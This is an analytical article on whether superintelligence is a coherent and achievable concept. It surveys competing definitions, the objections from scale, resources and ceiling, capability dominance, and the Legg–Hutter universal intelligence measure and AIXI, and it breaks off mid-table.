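# Whether Superintelligence Is a Coherent and Achievable Idea

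## What superintelligence means and what the objections deny

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to writing and planning. The idea dates from the 1960s, and by 2025 several leading AI companies had named it as their goal. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, and with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else.

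Superintelligence is important in debates about AI risk because many arguments for catastrophe begin with a machine far more capable than the people who made it. Critics object that the idea is confused, that nobody could obtain the resources to build such a machine, or that even the best possible machine would be only a little better than we are. The strength of each objection depends on how the critic defines superintelligence, and definitions vary widely in how much capability they require.

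### Where the main definitions set the bar

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates rapidly. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument for a technological singularity to this passage. However, the argument only requires a machine that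 is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine could start the process Good described even if it wrote novels poorly and so didn't meet his definition.

Half a century later Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, relaxed the condition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) quotes his definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" lets the machine do worse than people at a few things, and "of interest" excludes domains that nobody cares about. But "humans" could mean a typical person, the best person in each field, or people working together, and "greatly" has no number attached. Later in the book Bostrom describes a machine that first matches an individual human baseline, then matches the combined intellectual capability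 of all humanity, and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater than that combined capability. His general definition covers most of the enormous range between outperforming one gifted person and outperforming all of humanity at work.

Bostrom also described three forms that a superintelligence could take, each of which has a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. *Collective superintelligence* describes a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that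 can be split up and done in parallel. *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the gap between other animals and people, or between people who have a certain cognitive capacity and people who lack it.

Some forms of superintelligence are easier to measure than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Speed and numbers can be measured in units, but nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, since a system can improve in quality in several different ways. Quality superintelligence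 also has to be defined by what people can solve in practice. In principle, people can solve whatever a computer can, because a person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out every step of any program by hand. A quality superintelligence is therefore one that solves what people never would in any realistic amount of time. Bostrom held that each form is best suited to different tasks, which he called its direct reach, but that any of them could in time produce the others, so all three have the same indirect reach.

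Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as exceeding what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which surpassed people only at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which did so only at predicting the shapes of proteins. They compare ASI with groups because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it unclear whether the fair comparison is with one person or many.

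They also give a rough numerical threshold, which Good and Bostrom did not. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work adds up to at least a couple of hundred thousand years of labour, about the effort of an entire specialised research field. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because better tools make people more capable, so "human level" rises as technology improves. Without that limit, a group of experts could, at the extreme, match any ASI by first building one and then giving it the problem.

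Genewein and colleagues considered but did not adopt an even stricter test, which counts a system as an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its results. They also accept that a machine that performs at expert level in every field, but no higher, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI. They base their formal account loosely on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks.

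### Looser use in public

Outside the technical literature, the word covers much more. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The one-sentence statement doesn't define the term, but a note on its context says the companies want to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A signatory who explained the statement in Asia Times used nearly the same words. This description is close in breadth to Bostrom's definition but vaguer about the margin, since a machine could outperform everyone "significantly", in the ordinary sense of the word, without being far beyond the best human experts.

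Company leaders also use different standards. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) treats AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. His standard for AGI is higher than that of Genewein and colleagues, who use the median person as their benchmark. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He thus compares the machine with one outstanding individual at a time, across most fields rather than virtually all.

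In September 2026 the US government dropped the comparison with people. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has, for now, the same legal meaning as the old one. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. An email filter or a program that recommends films would fit this definition.

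On the same day, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits for advanced models. Trump defended the word "super" as the best and simplest available, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. His order gave the president's science adviser sixty days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). So "super intelligence" in an official American document from this period may refer to ordinary software.

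### Intelligence, performance and power

Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues all define their machine by what it can do. Discussion then moves quickly to how intelligent the machine is, and then to what it could bring about, as if these were one subject. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, criticizes him for giving hardly any space to defining intelligence and for using three different conceptions of it. Whether or not this is fair to Bostrom, it is important to distinguish intelligence from performance and from power.

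Performance is how well a system does a particular task under particular conditions. Anyone who has fixed the task and the scoring can measure it. Intelligence is the capacity we suppose lies behind good performance on many tasks, and we have to infer it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a system generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments.

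Inferring a system's intelligence from its performance can lead us to overestimate or underestimate it. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general ability. They argue that such scores at best correlate with one type of cognitive capacity in humans. A server running a language model will achieve nothing in a desert without electricity, but it would be unfair to call the model unintelligent for that reason.

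Power over events is the extent to which a system can change what happens in the world. It depends on intelligence, but also on money, equipment, access, whether other people cooperate or resist, and how predictable the situation is. Amodei lists "pure intelligence" separately from the interfaces through which the system could order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions. Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for ASI, but they stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they do not assume that it could cure ageing or restore the planet's climate. An argument that starts from test results and concludes that a machine would control the world needs two steps, one from performance to intelligence and another from intelligence to power, and a critic may accept one and reject the other.

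### Four questions under one heading

In the summer of 2026 Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived, meaning the point at which people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the reply of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant, and also that "we just are not actually there yet". He was making two complaints, one about meaning and one about fact. Arguments over superintelligence mix at least four questions in this way:

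- Meaning: is the concept clear enough that informed people who examined the same machine would mostly agree on whether it qualifies?
- Possibility: do mathematics and physics leave room for such a system, whatever it might cost?
- Resources: could anyone build it with the chips, electricity, data and money that people can actually obtain?
- Height: how far above people would it be?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next. Genewein and colleagues discuss Universal AI, an agent that by definition gets the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. A formula defines it exactly, but it is incomputable, so real systems can only approach it. For less extreme systems, they consider it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They add that diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute (the amount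 of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) might determine what level AI reaches. Their answer is roughly "yes" on possibility, with the question of resources left open. Height is a separate question too. A machine that matched the best expert in every field but surpassed none of them is clearly described and might be both possible and buildable with available resources, but it would not be far above the best human experts.

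The answers also depend on the definition. A machine that clearly beat every individual at nearly everything would meet the description in the 2025 statement, but a research field given ten years could still outperform it, so it would fail the test that Genewein and colleagues set. Claims that superintelligence is impossible, or that we have the resources to build it, therefore say very little until the speaker gives a definition. Timing is a separate question, since someone can answer "yes" to the questions of meaning, possibility and resources and still not expect superintelligence this century.

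### The three objections

The objection from scale concerns what superintelligence means. It holds that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, with no non-arbitrary way to combine them into a single quantity. If so, "more intelligent than people" has no definite meaning without further detail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the argument at length, and The Week quotes a short version from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". This view doesn't require a low opinion of machines, and Riemer and Peter grant that AI already vastly exceeds us at some tasks.

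According to the objection from resources, each gain in ability takes more computation, electricity, data and research effort than the last. On this view, because all of these are limited, progress will nearly stop before any machine far surpasses people. Someone could accept this objection about resources and still think that the concept is clear and that physics permits such a machine. Some critics also address whether superintelligence is possible, by adding limits that no amount of spending could remove, such as problems that no computer can solve or facts that nobody has recorded.

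The objection from the ceiling is that many tasks have a best achievable result, and that people, with their tools and institutions, may already come close to it. If so, even the best possible machine would do only slightly better than people, however much computation it had. That would limit how far machines could surpass us. It would also rule out superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because the machine would not "greatly" exceed people, though it might still qualify under a less demanding definition.

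Critics sometimes raise all three objections together, but the objections from scale and from the ceiling are hard to reconcile. Calling the best possible machine "only slightly better" than people overall places machines and people on a common scale, and the objection from scale is that no such scale exists. A critic who wants to keep both objections has to make the ceiling claim separately for each task.

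## Comparing minds without a single scale

Minds are good at different things, and the objection from scale builds on this fact. The technology writer Kevin Kelly put the objection bluntly in an essay of April 2017 for the online magazine Backchannel, which also appeared on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Because intelligence is not a single dimension, he wrote, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

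1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to weight these abilities and combine them into a single quantity.
3. One mind can be smarter than another only if it has more of such a quantity.
4. Therefore, "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

Kelly's conclusion depends on the third premise, which he doesn't state. His opponents mostly grant that intelligence has many dimensions, but they deny that we need a single quantity to compare two minds.

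### Why no weighting is the correct one

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to a scale of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and a superintelligence louder still. He argues that if this picture were right, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has a measurement that would do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its mind is less capable than ours in other ways.

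Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why designing a better test wouldn't refute Kelly. Suppose that researchers list every type of cognitive task, weight each type, measure a system's performance on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that gives a low score to any system that is very bad at something important. Under this method, Model X, the system scores 3.56. Someone else could build a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different score, and nothing about intelligence itself determines which model we should use.

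The first difficulty is deciding which abilities to include. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is unclear whether this ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do. Using people as the standard would favour whatever our species happens to find easy. We learn languages without effort and are poor at abstract logic, and a test designed around another species would weight these abilities differently. The weights would be less arbitrary if a single general ability underlay performance on all these tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists, but evidence about how strongly abilities correlate could count against their view.

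### What the critics conclude

Kelly also claims that people do not have general-purpose minds and that AI systems won't either. He thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does a bit of everything will do none of it very well, like a Swiss Army knife. He points out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects that many AI systems will likewise exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

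Kelly's prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He describes a possible machine that does everything we do better than we do, and predicts that nobody will build it. If that description is clear enough to support a prediction, "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more modest criticism in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He objected that Bostrom writes equations for intelligence as though it had a well-defined, one-dimensional value. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplifying assumption, but thought that parts of the argument depend on it, above all the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. He did not call the concept of superintelligence meaningless, and he granted that some related quantities,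 such as processing speed and memory size, are well defined. But he said we don't know how they relate to intelligence itself.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with weaknesses that few people share, sometimes within a single domain. Such a system might never resemble a person overall. They think strange intelligence is much more likely than a general superintelligence that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. So they too treat general superintelligence as possible in principle, and they object to the idea partly because they find it improbable.

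In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, accept the word "superhuman" but object to "general". They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that matter for survival, and that we think of ourselves as general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write.

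Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters less for superintelligence than it may seem, because a superintelligence has to beat people at the things people do. If human abilities are as narrow as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, it has to beat them at fewer things.

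They propose a new goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This definition compares machines with people one task at a time, so it doesn't require an overall score.

### Rankings that leave some pairs unranked

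When we call one system smarter than another, we could have either of two kinds of ranking in mind. In a *total order*, such as people ranked by height, we can compare any two things, and either one ranks above the other or they tie. In a *partial order*, some pairs have no ranking. Both kinds are transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

Dominance gives a partial order. Let a system's capability profile be the list of its levels of performance, one for each kind of task. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. Suppose that we score a person and two AI systems from 0 to 10 on the same three tasks:

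- The person scores (5, 5, 5).
- System X scores (9, 9, 2).
- System Y scores (8, 8, 8).

Y dominates the person. X does not, because it does worse than the person on the third task, but the person doesn't dominate X either. X and Y are also unranked, since X is better on the first two tasks and Y is better on the third.

We can force these three profiles into a total order by taking a weighted average of each one's scores, with positive task weights that sum to one. If the third task has weight *w*, X scores 9 − 7*w*. The person scores 5 and Y scores 8 whatever the weights. X therefore beats the person when *w* is below 4/7, or about 57%, and beats Y when *w* is below 1/7, or about 14%.

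| Weight of the third task | Person | System X | System Y | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | X, Y, person |
| 33% | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | Y, X, person |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | Y, person, X |

X can come first, second or last, depending only on how much weight we give the third task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about systems like X. But Y ranks above the person in every row, and would under any other positive weights. Y's overall lead is the weighted average of its leads on the separate tasks. When one profile dominates another, none of those leads is negative and at least one is positive, so the average must be positive. Conversely, if a system is behind on even one task, a critic can put nearly all the weight on that task and rank the system below people. So a system dominates people exactly when it comes out ahead under every positive weighting.

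Checking for dominance also requires less measurement than averaging. We only have to know which system did better at each task, without deciding how many points of chess are worth one point of novel-writing. The result doesn't depend on using averages, either. Y would stay ahead under the kind of formula Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention, which penalises incompetence, as long as the formula never lowers a system's score for doing better at a task.

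Ranking systems by which one wins on more tasks can produce a cycle. If A scores (3, 1, 2) on three tasks, B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3), then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical paper on judging which of two agents is more intelligent, notes that many practical methods of comparing agents are not transitive.

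### Superhuman without a single scale

The main reply to Kelly is that a system that outperforms people on every dimension of intelligence is smarter than they are in a clear sense, however the dimensions are weighted. Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* illustrates this with baseball. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. There may be no correct way to weight these skills, but all major-league centre fielders are vastly better at the job than the post's author, because they all beat him at every skill. The post also concludes that if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, machines will overtake us gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment.

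In the same example, dominance ranks a professional above an amateur, but it probably leaves most pairs of professionals unranked, because one hits better and the other throws better. Dominance is therefore most likely to produce a ranking when the gap is large, as it is by definition with superintelligence.

A reader who commented on the post questioned the comparison, asking whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as we understand the skills that make up centre fielding, which we can measure objectively. We probably don't. However, profiles can list tasks instead of components, although someone still has to choose the tasks. For example, we can check whether a system writes better proofs than we do without knowing which mental faculties that takes.

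The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale by citing a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). The parody argues that machines could never be larger than humans. It reasons that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight or volume, that people differ on all of these, and that there are infinitely many other ways to measure size, so any future machine will be larger than us on some metrics and smaller on others. The argument is obviously bad, since a cargo ship is larger than a person, and the newsletter treats the objection about intelligence as the same quibble.

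The parody refutes the claim that a concept with many dimensions can't support comparisons, but it doesn't show whether machines will be ahead on all the dimensions that matter. Height, weight and volume tend to increase together, so a much heavier object is usually also taller and bulkier. The analogy assumes that cognitive abilities in machines also increase together, which is a separate question.

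Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, give a different reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with critics such as Davis that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But they argue that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

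This reply can't rest on dominance, where one mind is better than another in every way, because by that standard people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, or even squirrels. The AGI Friday post acknowledges that an adult human isn't smarter than a chimp in every way, but argues that people can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and that at some point the things chimps do better stop mattering.

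So defenders of superintelligence also need a looser standard, by which one system is smarter than another if it scores higher under every weighting that anyone would seriously propose. If nobody would give the third task more than half the total weight, X counts as smarter than the person, even though X doesn't dominate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to rely on a similar standard when they say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The looser standard lets us rank more pairs of systems, but people have to agree on which weightings are serious, and they may not.

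Philosophers face the same choice when they rank outcomes that are good in several respects. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) distinguishes the principle that dominance is sufficient to make one outcome better than another from the principle that it is necessary, and describes the second as much more controversial. Likewise, if a machine doesn't dominate us, there may still be a fact about which of us is smarter.

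### How likely a machine is to dominate people

Dominance makes "smarter than humans" meaningful, but it is a very demanding condition. Suppose we divide cognitive work into 100 domains, and a future system has a 90% chance of beating people in each. On average it would win in 90 domains, but if the chances are independent, the probability that it wins in all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with a 99% chance in each domain, the probability of winning in all of them would be only about 37%.

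The low probability comes mostly from assuming that success in each domain is independent. If one common cause decided success in every domain, the chance of winning in all 100 would be 90%, the same as in one. Real abilities presumably fall between these extremes. Independence also becomes less believable as we divide the domains more finely. Splitting chess into openings, middle games and endgames would lower the calculated probability further, even though the machine would be no worse at chess.

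The calculation also treats the system's weaknesses as a matter of luck, although developers can look for the domains in which it does worse than people and work on those. If they raised its chance of winning in each domain to 99.9%, its chance of winning in all 100 would be about 90%, even if the results were independent. Dominance is therefore likely only if abilities rise together or developers improve each weak one.

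Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a single system could be the best at everything. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task harms its performance on another because the two compete for the model's capacity. They conclude that an AI that both does laundry and predicts how proteins fold is unlikely to match a specialist system at protein folding.

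This is a good reason to expect specialised machines to beat general ones, but a much weaker reason to expect people to beat them. A superintelligence only has to fold proteins far better than we do, not better than the best protein-folding program. The theorem also concerns all possible problems, of which human tasks are a tiny part. Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. If every part beat people at its own task and the system reliably chose the right part, it would dominate people. The same response applies to Kelly's comparison with industrial machines. It is awkward to build one machine that can both lift like a crane and run fast, but one computer can run many specialised programs.

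The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose objections prompted the AGI Friday post, still expects every AI system to have some serious weaknesses, however skilled it becomes. He thinks a capable system will learn to work around many of them, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But a system that attempts something big will run into problems it handles very badly. If he is right, no machine will ever dominate people in the strict sense. He adds that a catastrophe would still be possible, but would look weirder than most depictions of one.

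We therefore can't infer much about a system's overall ability from one foolish mistake. If intelligence were a single quantity, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far less intelligent than us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. Such a mistake proves only that the system falls short of dominance.

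### What "virtually all" permits, and who chooses the domains

Bostrom's definition doesn't require dominance, because "virtually all" leaves room for some weaknesses. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the definition with a hypothetical machine that beats people in 17 of 20 domains (85%), and contrasts it with a "savant" that beats them in only two.

Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend heavily on the threshold. The system with an independent 90% chance of winning in each of 100 domains has about a 96% chance of winning in at least 85 of them, a 6% chance of winning in at least 95, and almost no chance of winning in all 100. Two people who agree about this system's abilities would therefore disagree about whether it will probably count as superhuman if one reads "virtually all" as 85% and the other reads it as 95%.

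Counting domains also gives each one equal weight. A system that can't remember what it was doing an hour ago has a far more serious weakness than one that is worse than people at judging wine. The count partly reflects this, because a system with such a poor memory would also fall behind people in research, management and any other long task. But an important weakness may not affect many entries on the list, particularly if the list divides mathematics into ten domains and counts all dealings with other people as one.

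Bostrom's definition also covers only domains "of interest", which leaves open whose interest counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that the usual lists favour tasks that graduate students and professors have traditionally taken pride in. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their definition to tasks with "utility", but leave utility undefined and say that their argument doesn't depend on it. Their proposal avoids an overall score, but someone must still decide which tasks are important enough to include.

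A purpose gives us a reason to choose some domains over others. An employer cares about the tasks in a particular job. Bostrom, who is concerned with what a machine could do to the world, concentrates on strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine might be superhuman on one of these lists and not on the other. Part of the objection from scale is still correct, because no list suits every purpose. A claim about superintelligence should therefore specify the domains it covers.

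The AGI Friday post proposes defining AGI as the point when we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than people. This standard is close to dominance and far above the usual one of a typical person. The definition avoids a fixed list, but when a system qualifies would depend partly on how hard people look for its weaknesses.

### Claims that still need a measure

One system can dominate another by any margin, however small. A system that scored (5.1, 5.1, 5.1) would dominate the person in the example, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. We can often measure the lead on a single task, for example by comparing how long each system takes or how many errors it makes, so "far exceeds" can have a clear meaning for one task at a time. We can't say how much smarter one system is overall until we choose a way to combine results across tasks.

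"Twice as intelligent" has the same problem even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose we give a mouse a score of 1, an ordinary person 5 and Einstein 6. The gap between the mouse and the ordinary person is then four times the gap between the ordinary person and Einstein. If we replace each score with 2 raised to that power, the scores become 2, 32 and 64. The order is the same, but Einstein is now twice as intelligent as the ordinary person, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the person and the mouse. Unless something independent fixes the units, neither set of scores is more accurate.

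The shape of growth also depends on the scale. A system that scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years improves steadily, but on the other scale it scores 2, 4, 8 and 16 and improves exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the related point that a graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and intelligence can't be that quantity without a linear ordering of minds.

The lack of a single scale affects sceptics as much as enthusiasts. Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it", although he also held that it has no single metric. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that exponential improvements in computation and algorithms add levels to a hierarchy one at a time. Growth is steady if we count those levels, but we could equally well count something else. Each man's claim becomes testable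 once he names a measure, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, and it is then a claim about that measure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, answered Davis on this point in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Bostrom had labelled his equations as illustrations and had written that a surface in a many-dimensional space, instead of a single number, could represent a system's abilities. He also doubted that a single number would be very informative. If we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be good at test questions and little else.

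MIRI prefers a version of the intelligence explosion argument from David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. If we can create systems better at programming than we are, those systems can create still better programmers, and other reasoning abilities will improve along with programming. MIRI also compares minds by speed instead of intelligence. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, and we can state this without a scale of intelligence.

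These versions avoid Davis's complaint about one-dimensional intelligence, but they need a further argument that gains in one ability would carry over to others. If intelligence were one quantity, a machine that became more intelligent by getting better at programming would automatically get better at everything else. With many separate abilities, programming could improve rapidly while persuasion or experimental science lagged far behind, and MIRI lists this among the questions its argument leaves open.

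## Attempts to define one universal measure of intelligence

The objection from scale would be much weaker if someone found a way to weight tasks that didn't depend on human interests. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to derive one from the theory of computation. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarized the features common to many informal definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that phrase into a formula that gives any agent, human or machine, a single number.

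### The Legg–Hutter score term by term

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this pattern. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

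The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over environments μ. Its parts are:

- Σ, the sum, covers every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
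- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected answer to what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

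*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Without Occam's razor, it is unclear why simplicity should determine each environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter estimate how some simple agents would rank. One that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low, because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, so they suggest that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

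Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so building a practical test from it isn't straightforward.

### AIXI and the continuum from AGI to superintelligence

Hutter had devised Universal AI, the agent with the highest possible score, several years earlier and called it AIXI. It works as follows:

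1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its situation, and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, using the same weights as the score.
2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. It considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer could run AIXI, because the first step requires K, which is incomputable, and the third would require far too much computation even if K were known.

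AIXI has the best average performance over all computable environments, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of our world. Google's self-driving system would do better on the road and worse in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues add that a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tasks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

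Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum. They don't need to draw exact boundaries, because they only require superintelligence to score significantly higher than AGI. AIXI is the continuum's known endpoint, so researchers can study superintelligence by asking what limits apply even to AIXI, as well as by extrapolating from today's systems.

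They describe this use of the score as "not literal", and they accept that a real system may be well above people on some tasks and below them on others. The continuum gives "more intelligent than people" a precise meaning, but nobody has measured where people fall on it, so we can't use it to work out how much more intelligent than people a system could be.

### How the reference machine affects the ranking

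A program's length depends on the language it's written in. A language with a built-in command for shuffling cards allows shorter programs for card games. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, but infinitely many such machines exist and their formula doesn't specify one.

Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, but the score uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of ten bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

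Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On machine 1, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 6, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. On machine 2, the lengths are reversed.

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
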